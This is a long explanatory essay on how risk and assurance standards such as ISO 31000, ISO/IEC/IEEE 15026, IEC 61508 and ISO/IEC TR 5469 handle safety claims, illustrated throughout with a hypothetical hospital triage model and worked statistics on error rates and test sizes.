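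An organisation that adopts a safety objective still decides how to word it and what to do when safety conflicts with cost or growth. If the vendor aims for no more than one death a year overall, it can meet that aim even if all the deaths are among the 2,000 patients whom the model ranks badly. An objective that no group of patients shall face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 would protect them. ISO advises organisations to set out how they deal with conflicting objectives, but it does not advise them to put safety first.

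In 2018, ISO added the option of reconsidering the objectives to the evaluation step. The hospital that found one death a year against a limit of one every two years could decide that its aim had been unrealistic and relax it. This may be sensible for a sales target, but for a safety limit it lets the party that creates the risk also decide how much risk is acceptable, within the law.

Deussen (2022), in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894*, sorted official definitions of risk partly by asking "Risk to whom?" In ISO 31000, the risk is to the organisation. Deussen contrasted this with a definition from an ISO report on protective clothing, which refers to harm to the individual exposed to the hazard. The international guidance on AI risk that Deussen helped to edit was also written from the organisation's viewpoint, but the Europeans later rejected that viewpoint for the AI Act.

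### Leitch and Aven against Purdy

The journal *Risk Analysis* published two opposed reviews of the new standard in 2010. Grant Purdy, who had worked on the Australian standard and in ISO's working group, defended it. Matthew Leitch, a consultant, found it unclear and impossible to comply with. He thought it would lead to illogical decisions and complained that it offered little on probability, data and models.

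Purdy (2010), in *ISO 31000:2009*, pointed to the four years, seven drafts and hundreds of professionals behind the standard. It aimed to provide a simple way of thinking about risk that would begin to resolve the inconsistencies between fields. Purdy conceded that this would be hard on people whose specialist language differed from the new standard, and called compromise an inevitable consequence of standardisation. A shared vocabulary is useful because a hospital board, for example, can hardly compare a budget overrun with a safety problem if its accountants and engineers mean different things by "high risk". But the number of drafts shows only that many people could accept the wording, which could still be vague. John Adams, in *ISO 31000: Dr Rorschach meets Humpty Dumpty*, reported reading the document without finding out what a risk manager was expected to do.

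An example helps in assessing Leitch's charge of illogical decisions. Suppose the screen that displays the triage rankings sometimes freezes, killing one patient every ten years. That is well under the hospital's limit of one death every two years, so at the evaluation step the hospital may decide to do nothing further. It would then never reach the treatment step, where it would have learned that a £500 part prevents the fault. Comparing a risk with a threshold before looking at the options can leave a very cheap improvement undone. Fischhoff and colleagues had made the underlying point in 1981, arguing that people accept options rather than risks.

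Terje Aven of the University of Stavanger in Norway became the most persistent academic critic. Aven (2011) argued in *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology* that Guide 73 failed in several ways to define its key terms consistently and meaningfully. He thought the guide's quality mattered because ISO 31000 and much of the field relied on it.

Aven and Aven (2011), in *On how to understand and express enterprise risk*, raised a deeper objection by challenging the idea of basing risk on defined objectives at all. They criticised both ISO and COSO, an American framework for company-wide risk management that defines risk as the possibility of an event that adversely affects objectives. Their alternative, as summarised in *What is risk?*, combines events and their consequences with the uncertainty attached to them. On this account, the patients of the triage model are at risk whether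 or not the vendor has an objective concerning them. ISO's definition brings that risk into the vendor's analysis only if it affects one of the vendor's objectives, such as avoiding claims or protecting patients.

Aven's other main concern was how much people know when they state a probability. Aven (2010) cited one researcher who found that risk assessments commonly underestimate uncertainty, and another who considered it irrational and unscientific to use them without strong knowledge of the probabilities. For example, two hospitals could both report an error rate of 1 in 10,000 for the triage model. If one found 50 dangerous errors in 500,000 visits, the 95% confidence interval for its rate would run from about 1 in 13,500 to 1 in 7,600. If the other found a single error in 10,000 visits, its interval would run from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. If both hospitals list only "1 in 10,000"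 in a table of risks, their boards may not realise that the second has very little evidence for its rate. Both intervals also assume that future patients will resemble past ones.

### Which objections survive the 2018 edition

The criticism that nobody could comply with ISO 31000 applies much less to the 2018 edition than to the 2009 one. In 2009, ISO told organisations to "comply with the principles" at all levels, draw up a comprehensive list of risks, and consider all significant causes and consequences. A hospital, for example, could not be sure it had met these requirements. The 2018 edition offers the principles as guidance and no longer asks for a comprehensive list.

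The complaint about unclear vocabulary still applies, in a different form. The 2018 edition cut the number of defined terms from 29 to 8, which removed many of the definitions that the critics disliked. But it still relies on "risk criteria", which it no longer defines, and readers now need ISO 31073 for the rest of the vocabulary.

The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 partly meets the objection about illogical decisions. It no longer lists the level at which risk becomes acceptable or tolerable among the factors to consider when setting criteria, and it calls for weighing benefits against costs when selecting a treatment. But an organisation should still specify how much risk it may take, and it may still stop at the evaluation step, so the hospital with the freezing screen could follow this edition and miss the £500 part.

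The critics' arguments about probability and knowledge are stronger against the definition of risk than against the process. Both editions advise analysts to consider how confident they are and to tell decision makers about their assumptions and disagreements. A hospital that did this would not hide the difference between 50 errors and one. The definition does not require it, though, and ISO made the role of knowledge less visible in 2018 by removing the note on uncertainty. Leitch's point about mathematics also stands. ISO 31000 contains no method for calculating anything, so it cannot justify a figure such as 1 in 50,000 on its own. That is reasonable for a document meant for every kind of organisation, and ISO leaves techniques to a companion standard, IEC 31010.

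The objection to defining risk in terms of objectives still applies in full, because ISO did not change the definition. It is also the most important objection for safety. If patients' deaths affect none of the vendor's objectives, the definition does not count them as a risk, and better vocabulary or statistics would not change that.

Aven (2017) returned to the definition in *The flaws of the ISO 31000 conceptualisation of risk*, shortly before the second edition appeared. Aven and Ylönen (2019) observed in *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields* that standards such as ISO 31000 were gaining influence in safety despite rather strong criticism of their quality. Practitioners have complained too. New Zealand Security Magazine's *ISO 31000:2018 must be reformed! Risk and resilience experts make the case* (2023) reported on a white paper that traced the standard to models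 from the 1980s and called for a thorough overhaul.

ISO still confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023, but began revising it in October 2024. *ISO/CD 31000*, the project entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), gives 1 March 2026 as the deadline for national bodies to comment on the committee draft. ISO also lists a group on "societal risk management" in the same committee, separate from the one revising ISO 31000. ISO's public summary of the draft repeats the scope of the 2018 edition, so it is not yet clear whether the definition of risk will change.

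## ISO 15026 asks for a justified claim, 1998–2025

An organisation that follows ISO 31000 judges its own risks and does not have to convince anyone else. ISO 15026 is meant for situations where one party has to decide whether to believe another, such as a hospital buying a triage model from a vendor.

The standard began as a 12-page document about software. ISO's *Information technology* (1998) defined an integrity level as the range within which a property of a component must stay to keep the system's risks "within tolerable limits". The property is reliability for a component that prevents accidents, and how often it fails for a component whose failure could cause an accident, like the triage model.

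Developers first had to analyse the risks of the whole system and check that they were tolerable. The software then received the integrity level that matched the system's worst risk, unless the design justified a lower one. For example, a design in which a nurse rechecks the rankings might justify a lower level. The developer negotiated these decisions with an independent "integrity assurance authority", which certified the result. ISO called the idea of such an authority fundamental to using the standard properly. In 1998, ISO also defined safety as the expectation that a system will not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The current edition does not define safety.

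ISO (2010) then started a series on the broader subject of claims and what supports them. ISO published the first document as a technical report because it considered the subject still under development. Integrity levels became one of the series' four parts, each of which can be used on its own.

| Part | Current edition | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Vocabulary and concepts | December 2025 | Defines the terms for the series |
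| 2, Assurance case | November 2022 | Sets requirements for the structure of an assurance case |
| 3, System integrity levels | October 2023 | Sets requirements for defining and using integrity levels |
| 4, Assurance in the life cycle | May 2021 | Advises on making a claim true, and showing that it is, from design to disposal |

ISO issued a draft of a new Part 4 in 2026.

### How the two vocabularies came together

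The 2025 edition of Part 1 pairs ISO 31073's definition of risk with Guide 51's definition of tolerable risk, a combination that dates from 2015. In Part 1, ISO (2013) still defined risk as the probability of an event combined with its consequence, which is close to Guide 51's definition. The 2015 edition of Part 3 replaced this with the objective-based definition, limited it to negative effects, and added tolerable risk and the narrower meaning of risk treatment. Part 1 adopted these definitions in 2019.

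ISO's definition of risk does not mention harm, so two more terms connect it to safety. A "property-of-interest" is something whose loss counts as a negative effect, such as human life or a company's assets. In the hospital example, it is the patients' lives. A "dangerous condition" is a state of the system that leads to loss when the surroundings are also in a bad state. Here it is an urgent patient placed far down the list, and the bad surroundings are a crowded waiting room where no nurse looks at that patient. The risk is then the likelihood and severity of the resulting death, which gives the same 1 in 50,000 as Guide 51.

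The result depends on which property-of-interest the user chooses. If a vendor chooses its own assets, it can treat the risk by buying insurance, which would not work if the property were patients' lives. A hospital that reads "the residual risk is tolerable" in a vendor's document should therefore check which property the vendor chose. Whatever the property, risk treatment now has to eliminate the risk or make it tolerable, so keeping a risk that is not yet tolerable no longer counts as treatment.

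Tolerable risk still depends on "the current values of society", but under Part 3, whoever defines the integrity levels specifies it. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, this can be a standards organisation, an industry group or a department within a company. Stakeholders usually agree on the risk criteria, which must be consistent with laws and contracts. A vendor's own department could therefore specify what risk society tolerates. Only the authority that certifies compliance has to be independent.

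### A claim about the triage model

ISO/IEC/IEEE define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. A claim is a true-or-false statement that limits the value of a clearly defined property. It also limits the uncertainty about that value, for a stated time and under stated conditions. "The model is accurate" does not meet this definition. The hospital could write instead:

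*The model dangerously under-ranks a patient in fewer than 1 in 10,000 visits, with 95% confidence, among adults at this hospital, for 12 months or until someone retrains the model.*

| Element | In the triage claim | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Share of visits in which the model puts a patient who needs treatment at once below tenth place | The vendor and the hospital count different errors |
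| Limit on its value | Below 1 in 10,000 | No test result could contradict the claim |
| Limit on uncertainty | 95% confidence | Ten visits without an error might seem enough |
| Duration | 12 months or until retraining | The vendor applies the claim to a version nobody tested |
| Conditions | Adults at one hospital | The vendor applies the claim to children, or to another hospital |

The duration and conditions can be uncertain too. The hospital may not know when the vendor will retrain the model or how old an unconscious patient is.

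A hospital that found 50 dangerous errors in 500,000 visits cannot make this claim. Its best estimate is exactly 1 in 10,000, and with 95% confidence it can say only that the rate is below about 1 in 7,900. Suppose that the vendor improves the model, and that the new version makes 25 errors when the hospital runs it on the records of 500,000 past visits. The 95% upper limit on the expected number of errors is then 34.9, so the upper limit on the rate is

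34.9 ÷ 500,000 ≈ 1 in 14,300.

This supports the claim with some margin. Far fewer visits could be enough, but the hospital would need about 30,000 even with no errors.

An average error rate, like an average risk of death, can hide a badly served group. If all five errors that the limit allows in a year occur among the 2,000 patients who are poorly represented in the training records, and each of them visits once, their error rate is 1 in 400. Protecting them requires a separate claim about their group. Under Part 4 (ISO, 2021), a developer should provide a justification for its choice of claim, so the hospital can at least ask why the vendor chose an average.

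### The argument and evidence beneath the claim

An assurance case breaks its main claim down into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. For the triage model, the argument could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model made 25 dangerous errors in 500,000 past visits | Test log and doctors' review of the records | Some patients went home and died elsewhere, so nobody recorded an error |
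| The vendor did not train the model on those records | The vendor's list of its training data | Another hospital supplied copies of some of them |
| Changes among patients will not raise the error rate by more than 40% next year | Error rates for each of the past ten years | A neighbouring emergency department closes and its patients come here |
| The hospital runs the version it tested | Installation record | The vendor sends an update overnight |
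| Nurses enter data as they did in the past | Monthly audit of entries | On busy nights they skip blood pressure |

The 40% comes from the margin in the test result. If the true rate is at the upper limit of 1 in 14,300, a 40% rise brings it to about 1 in 10,200, which still meets the claim.

Part 2 of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 requires each item of evidence to come with its scope, assumptions and uncertainty, including how credible its source is. The vendor's list of training data deserves less trust than the hospital's own test log because the vendor has a product to sell. If nobody has gathered the yearly error rates, the author can use a placeholder called an "undeveloped argument", but the case remains incomplete.

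ISO 15026 also lets authors put "tolerability targets" in the context of the case, alongside definitions and basic assumptions. The argument then takes these targets as given, so the hospital's case does not show that 1 in 10,000 is the right limit.

Part 4 recommends combining different kinds of support, such as the reasons behind a design, test results, the record of similar products and data from use. A reviewer can read and judge the rules in conventional software, but the case for the triage model depends more on tests and data from use.

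The 95% in the test result covers only the luck of the sample. Suppose the hospital is also 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims, and that these doubts are independent. The chance that everything in the argument holds is then

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%.

To get back to 95% overall, the hospital would have to be more than 99% sure at each step. The calculation is rough, because the main claim could still be true if a sub-claim were false, and the hospital has only guessed how sure it is of each one. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice, and says that proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. ISO had conceded in 2013 that turning an amount of uncertainty into justified confidence is not "straightforward or well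 understood", and that decision makers still have to use their judgement.

### Integrity levels as degrees of confidence

ISO 15026 defined an integrity level as a range of values in 1998 and as a claim in 2013. Since 2015 it has defined it as a degree of confidence that a system meets a claim. ISO had already connected software levels with confidence in 1998. It reasoned that software fails only through mistakes in it, so a level for software indicates how confident people need to be that it will work.

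The hospital claims that having a nurse recheck the model's rankings catches at least half of the dangerous errors, and it defines low, medium and high integrity levels for this claim. For the low level, a written procedure and training records are enough. For the medium level, the hospital must also slip 100 known errors into the rankings during a trial and count how many the nurses catch. For the high level, an outside assessor must repeat that trial every three months. Each level requires stronger evidence for the same claim. A check with poor evidence may still work well, so ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish the level from the likelihood that the claim is true. They also admit that a level defined by confidence can be subjective.

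ISO/IEC/IEEE treat IEC 61508, with its ranges of failure probabilities, as one application of their more general scheme. In IEC 61508, the claim is that a protection system performs its safety functions satisfactorily.

Part 3 allows integrity levels to be defined only in areas with a substantial body of relevant experience, and only by people who understand the area well. Shutdown valves plainly qualify, but learning-based triage is much more doubtful because hospitals have had little time to learn how such models fail. In 2013, ISO recommended assurance cases over integrity levels for new kinds of risk or new ways of treating risk.

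This advice makes sense, but it is demanding because the developer of a new system has to make the whole argument in an assurance case, including choosing the main claim, and has few earlier cases to compare it with. With integrity levels, many projects can reuse a single argument that a list of requirements is sufficient.

### Can statistical evidence make an argument sound?

ISO/IEC/IEEE have also made the definition of an assurance case stricter. The 2019 edition of Part 1 defined it as a reasoned, auditable artefact that "supports the contention" that its main claim is satisfied, which left room for weak cases. The 2025 edition requires it to provide a "convincing and sound argument" for the claim, wording that first appeared in Part 2 in 2022. The notes use "sound" in its logical sense. A sound argument has only true premises and is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true whenever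 its premises are.

Test results alone cannot satisfy this definition. The model made 25 errors in 500,000 past visits, which makes it likely but not certain that its error rate next year will be below 1 in 10,000. The sample may have contained unusually few errors by chance, or next year's patients may differ.

The hospital can make the argument valid by adding the premise that past visits are independent random draws from the same population as next year's visits. Statistical theory then guarantees that the method used to calculate the upper limit of 1 in 14,300 gives a limit that is too low at most 5% of the time. ISO/IEC/IEEE allow a claim to include its uncertainty, so the hospital can claim only this much, and that conclusion follows from the premises.

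The remaining difficulty is whether the premises are true. Next year's patients will not come from exactly the same population, so the hospital is better off relying on the weaker premise in its table, that changes will raise the error rate by no more than 40%. This premise has a good chance of being true, and staff can check it as the year goes on, but on the day the hospital switches the model on, nobody can know whether it is true.

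Taken literally, the 2025 definition therefore means that the hospital cannot know in advance whether its document is an assurance case. If the error rate doubled in the spring, the document would never have been an assurance case. An auditor can check the logic and the evidence, but not whether the forecast will prove correct. Engineers who predict how often a valve will fail have the same problem, but they can support their forecast with an understanding of how valves wear out. Developers have no comparable theory of how a trained model will perform on patients unlike those in the tests.

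Other passages are less strict. Part 2 describes arguments that establish claims "only to the specified levels of validity and confidence", although logical validity has no levels. It also sets no requirements for the quality of a case's contents. BSI states the same limit in the scope of the previous edition. A vendor could therefore follow the required structure and still present poor evidence. Part 1's definition of an "assurance argument" requires it to be convincing and valid but does not require it to be sound.

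The most workable reading treats soundness as a goal. An author who takes it seriously has to write down "next year's patients will resemble past ones" as a premise, where a reviewer can challenge it. However, the notes to the 2025 definition omit a useful item. The 2019 note listed a justification for the choice of main claim among the contents of a case.

### Models supplied as a service

Since 2010, Part 1 has excluded assurance for "a service being operated and managed on an ongoing basis". Until 2019 the exclusion covered the whole series, but the 2025 edition applies it only to Part 1. Developers supply many AI models as services of this kind, running them on their own computers and letting customers use them over the internet. If the triage vendor did so, it could replace the model overnight. The hospital's claim lasts only until retraining, so it would then lapse, perhaps without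 anyone at the hospital knowing.

Despite the exclusion, a hospital can apply the series to each version of a hosted model, because ISO/IEC/IEEE tell users of Part 2 to maintain the assurance case as the system, its use or its surroundings change, and Part 4 covers operation and maintenance. But Part 1 offers no concepts for assuring the service itself, which the hospital would need to support a claim that the vendor will test every new version on the hospital's records before patients depend on it.

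### Nimrod and confirmation bias

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Engineers in several industries wrote safety cases before ISO began its series, and some AI developers later adopted the format. Its best-known failure involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

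Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and found that it had "missed the key dangers". In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety" in the military. The faults he found in its safety cases included excessive length, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, audits that looked only at process, and "prior assumptions of safety". People who already believe that an aircraft is safe may write the safety case only to document that belief.

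Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thought the format itself encourages this. She became the most prominent critic of safety cases with *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a working paper that other researchers date to 2011. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts confirmation bias first among her objections, meaning that people look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. The regulator may also adopt the outlook of those who present the evidence instead of opposing them.

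For example, an analyst asked to support the claim of 1 in 10,000 will count errors in the available records and may stop once the figure is low enough. If asked instead to find how the model could kill someone, the same analyst might begin with young women who have heart attacks, because the training records include few of them.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reported that researchers had shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Hobbs also noted that medical device certification increasingly requires safety cases, so the problem is relevant to a triage model. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other complaints from the literature, including a lack of guidance on constructing effective arguments and a poor ability to express uncertainty.

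Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who defend safety cases, rejected some criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write a safety case only at the end of development. But they accepted that the risk of confirmation bias was credible. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, doubted that safety cases were special in this respect. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair, because anyone who checks a design against a list of requirements can also see what they hope to see. But Ladkin offered no evidence that these engineers are free of the bias, and if they are not, both methods need a remedy.

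Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. He recommended calling them "Risk Cases", since they should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety". According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, he also wanted them to be short, proportionate, easy to understand and written in-house. A new name alone would probably do little. The hospital would benefit more if its own nurses and doctors helped write the case, because, unlike the vendor, they know what happens on a busy night.

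Independent review is the most common remedy, and ISO has required an independent authority for integrity levels since 1998. The Nimrod case shows that independence is not enough, since QinetiQ's involvement did not prevent the errors. A reviewer who only checks whether each claim has a supporting document will overlook the same dangers as the author. It would be better for the reviewer to look for dangerous errors that the case does not mention, using records the vendor has never seen.

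Authors can also record defeaters, which are reasons the argument may fail, like those in the last column of the hospital's table. Part 2 advises authors to counter unconscious bias by presenting as much uncertainty as they can. Defeaters go further because each is specific enough to investigate. The hospital can ask the vendor whether any of the test records reached it through another hospital, and it can check death registers for patients who went home. Recording defeaters does not help with dangers that nobody thinks of, so the hospital should ask people with no stake in the model to add to the list. It should also keep the list after approval, so that if the neighbouring emergency department closes in March, staff know to test the claim again at once instead of waiting for the 12 months to end.

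## Functional safety standards meet machine learning, 2016–2026

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, advises against artificial intelligence in software that has to reach safety integrity level 2 or above. Sovrano and Masetti (*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, 2022) took this to mean that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. They found equally strict advice in the standards derived from IEC 61508 for railways, machinery and the process industry.

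A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended", but has to give reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. The entry in the 2010 edition is titled "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which suggests software that works out for itself how to respond to a fault, so its drafters probably did not have modern neural networks in mind. But the reasons behind the advice still apply to such networks. As Sovrano and Masetti list them, AI may make it harder to show that software meets its safety specification and is free from design faults, simple enough to understand, predictable, verifiable and testable.

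### What a trained model lacks

For conventional safety software, engineers break system requirements down into software requirements and then component requirements, checking each step against the previous one. In April 2026, the European committee for railway electronics explained in a draft amendment to its software standard, EN 50716, why machine learning does not fit this process. According to the draft, as reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, nobody can trace a system requirement to a part of a trained model, and the training data probably omit some situations the software will encounter.

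In the triage model, the choice of training records takes the place of written requirements. ISO and IEC make this point in TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged. A tester can still check whether the model ranks a given patient badly, but has no specification for judging whether the whole model is correct.

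Design faults are also harder to trace and repair. If a conventional triage program under-ranks a patient, a programmer can find the faulty rule and change it without touching the others. If the model under-ranks young women with heart attacks, the vendor can add more records of such patients and retrain it. Retraining may improve their rankings, but it changes the model's internal numbers throughout and may worsen the rankings of elderly men with infections. Engineers normally keep safety measures separate so that they can test each one alone. TR 5469 describes this as impossible when the measures are all records in one training set.

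IEC 61508 also assumes that software which passed its tests will keep behaving the same way. Between retrainings, the triage model gives the same output for the same input, but its patients change. ISO and IEC distinguish data drift, where the inputs depart from those in training, from concept drift, where the right answer for a given input changes. Data drift occurs if a neighbouring emergency department closes and its older patients come to the hospital. Concept drift occurs if a new stroke treatment works only within two hours, so that patients whom the model correctly placed in the middle of the list now belong at the top. Retraining may correct both, but the hospital must then test the new model.

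The railway committee thought it "not yet possible to be confident" that techniques existing or under development could solve four problems: making the training data complete enough, verifying trained software whose structure nobody can analyse, checking that it has learned the right function, and dealing with adversarial attacks and missing causality. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input, meant to make the model give a wrong output.

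### Safety as a reduction of uncertainty

All these difficulties make the probability of harm uncertain, and the harm-based definition of risk does not mention this uncertainty. The philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Principles of engineering safety* (2008) that engineers have always tried to reduce this uncertainty as well as risk. For example, an engineer who designs a bridge to carry three times the expected load is allowing for heavy lorries, weak steel, calculation mistakes and unforeseen kinds of failure. Nobody can give probabilities for all of these. On this view, if two systems have the same estimated probability of harm, the one whose estimate is based on better knowledge is safer.

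Uncertainty about a probability can be averaged into a single probability, but the average leaves out how widely the possible harm varies. Suppose the triage model's error rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 5,263. The average is 1 in 10,000, so the next patient runs the same risk as with a model whose rate is certainly 1 in 10,000. But the hospital would face either one death in ten years or nearly two a year, and more testing could show which. Calculating the average also requires knowing how likely each rate is, which would be a guess for a new model with an incomplete set of training records.

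Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, brought the argument to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). Varshney defined safety as the minimisation of both risk and uncertainty for unwanted outcomes severe enough to count as harm. He started from the usual definition of risk in machine learning, which is the expected loss:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)].

Here h is the model, X is what it knows about a patient, Y is how urgent the patient really is, and L is the loss from a wrong answer. Since nobody knows the true distribution of patients, developers minimise the average loss on m past records instead:

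R_emp(h) = (1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

With enough records, the average loss on the records comes close to the average loss on future patients, provided that both come from the same distribution. Varshney objects that the distributions may differ in ways the developer does not know. Some kinds of patient may also be so rare that the records contain almost no information about them, and a low average loss gives little assurance of safety when a single decision can kill.

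One of his remedies is the equivalent of the bridge's safety factor. Let θ stand for a set of conditions the model might meet, and R*(θ) for the lowest risk that any available model could reach if the developer knew θ in advance. The developer then chooses the model with the smallest worst-case ratio:

minimise over h: max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ).

Suppose the vendor has two candidate models and considers two kinds of year.

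| | Dangerous errors per 100,000 visits, ordinary year | Same, after the neighbouring department closes | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 8 | 16 | – |
| Model A | 8 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Model B | 11 | 18 | 1.4 |

Ordinary training would favour model A, while Varshney's criterion selects model B. At 50,000 visits a year, choosing model B means 1.5 more dangerous errors in each ordinary year and 11 fewer in a year after the closure. The method protects only against conditions that somebody has listed, so it helps less with unknown dangers than the bridge's extra steel does.

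Varshney also suggested models that people can interpret, and a "reject option", where a model refers doubtful cases to a person. The triage model could refer such patients to a nurse. He warned that a model may appear most confident about kinds of patient that were rare in its training data, so it may fail to refer the patients who most need the nurse.

### How many visits a claim needs

If the model's true rate of dangerous errors is p and errors strike independently, the chance of seeing none in n visits is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below p, the hospital needs enough visits that a model with rate p would have no more than a 1 − C chance of getting through them without an error:

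(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost 3, so the hospital needs about 3/p visits without a dangerous error. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 visits.

This is the smallest possible test, and a good model will often fail it. If the true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed rate, the hospital should expect 1.5 errors in 30,000 visits and has only a 22% chance of seeing none. A larger test can allow some errors.

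| Dangerous errors allowed | Visits needed to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% |

The hospital must choose the size of the test beforehand. If it keeps adding visits until the result looks good, the 95% no longer holds.

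If the vendor retrains the model every quarter, each version ranks only 12,500 patients before it is replaced. A quarter without errors supports a claim that the error rate is at most about 1 in 4,200 with 95% confidence, or the original claim of 1 in 10,000 with 71% confidence. The hospital could not finish testing one version on live patients before the next arrived, so it has to run each new version on past records before use.

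IEC 61508 would set a far harder target if the ranking counted as a safety function in continuous use. Five dangerous errors a year are about 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, 57 times the upper limit for level 1. To meet that limit, the model could make at most one dangerous error every 11.4 years, or about every 570,000 visits. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 1.7 million visits without a dangerous error, which is 34 years of the department's work. Developers of conventional software don't have to run such a test, because the standard lets them use prescribed methods instead. Many of those methods are unavailable for a trained model, and the statistical tests that might replace them require more data than a hospital has.

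### What breaks independence

The formula assumes that visits are independent, but many are not. If 5,000 patients make six visits each, the hospital has 30,000 visits. But if the model either always or never under-ranks a given patient, the hospital has only 5,000 independent cases, which support a claim of about 1 in 1,700. A faulty thermometer can also cause a dozen errors in one night. A test that runs from July to September includes no winter infections, however many visits it covers.

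If doctors reviewing the records recognise only half of the dangerous errors, the hospital needs twice as many visits, or 60,000, to support the same claim.

Reusing the same test records also weakens the evidence. Suppose the vendor tries 20 versions, each with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, and tests every one on 30,000 visits. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%, and the vendor would offer that one to the hospital. Versions tested on the same records tend to make the same errors, so the real chance is lower. The hospital should still keep some records that the vendor never sees and use them only for the final choice.

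Small groups are the hardest to test. The hospital would need data from 30,000 visits to support a separate claim of 1 in 10,000 for the 2,000 patients whom the training records represent badly. At one visit each a year, such patients would take 15 years to make that many visits. The hospital could collect records from many other hospitals, accept a weaker claim for the group, or leave the ranking of these patients to nurses.

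### When old evidence still counts

Engineers often rely on a component's record in earlier products, and IEC 61508 accepts this for hardware under certain conditions. *Using Safety Application Notes to Aid Safety Designs* (Borres, 2026) summarises them. The component must have been used "essentially unchanged" in many different applications, with no faults or only unimportant ones. The most demanding version of the rule requires 10 million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with at least ten devices.

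A retrained model is not essentially unchanged, even if its code is identical, so one version's record does not count directly as evidence for the next. Evidence about the hospital's computers, the data feed and how nurses usually enter data can carry over, as long as these stay the same.

The hospital can also save work by comparing a new version with the old one on the same 500,000 visits. The new version can make a dangerous error only where the old one did or where the two rank a patient differently. If they differ meaningfully on 3,000 visits, doctors need to review only those and the old version's known errors. This reduces the doctors' work by more than 99%, but the test still needs just as many visits. The comparison also fails if doctors overlooked errors when they reviewed the old version.

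### TR 5469 sorts AI by technology and use

Some safety standards explicitly forbid AI and others do not address it, so in 2024 ISO and IEC published TR 5469 to help engineers decide what was possible. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. It includes both definitions of risk, labelling ISO 31000's "organizational" and the harm-based one "functional safety". TR 5469 describes both as valid for AI but uses the harm-based definition in all its advice.

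However, it describes tolerable risk as the level accepted "based on the current state of the art", whereas Guide 51 refers to the values of society. The two descriptions may lead to much the same limit for a mature product but could lead to very different limits for a learning-based system. If no triage model on the market did better than 1 error in 5,000 visits, that rate might be the state of the art, but patients would have no reason to accept it if nurses did better.

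ISO and IEC sort AI along two lines. The usage level depends on what the AI does in the system.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | What this might be in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can decide automatically | An alarm that summons the resuscitation team by itself |
| A2 | Part of such a system, but cannot decide automatically | A check on whether the alarm's sensors work |
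| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the alarm's code |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that writes the code for the sensor check |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The triage model, if a separate safety rule catches patients it misses |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A forecast of next month's staffing |

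The technology class depends on how far engineers can show that the AI has the properties safety requires. For class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. This class could include a simple score whose weights doctors chose by hand, or a learned model that people can fully analyse after training. For class II, existing standards cover part of the work, and engineers can identify additional methods for the rest. For class III, engineers know of no adequate methods. One system can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely class II or III.

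At usage level D, developers can apply existing standards whatever the class. At every other level, ISO and IEC knew of no suitable set of methods for class III. The line between classes II and III is therefore the most important, but also the least definite. A model belongs to class II if suitable additional methods exist, and disagreements between the developer and the assessor are usually about whether they do.

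For class II, TR 5469 recommends linking test data to the hazard analysis. Every dangerous scenario needs enough corresponding data, and the data should cover the scenario's reasonable variations. The results should also stay stable under small changes that a person would consider irrelevant. If the hospital had listed "heart attack without chest pain" as a scenario, testers would have looked for such records, found few young women among them and collected more. The report also states a limit of training: "What is not in the data cannot be learned."

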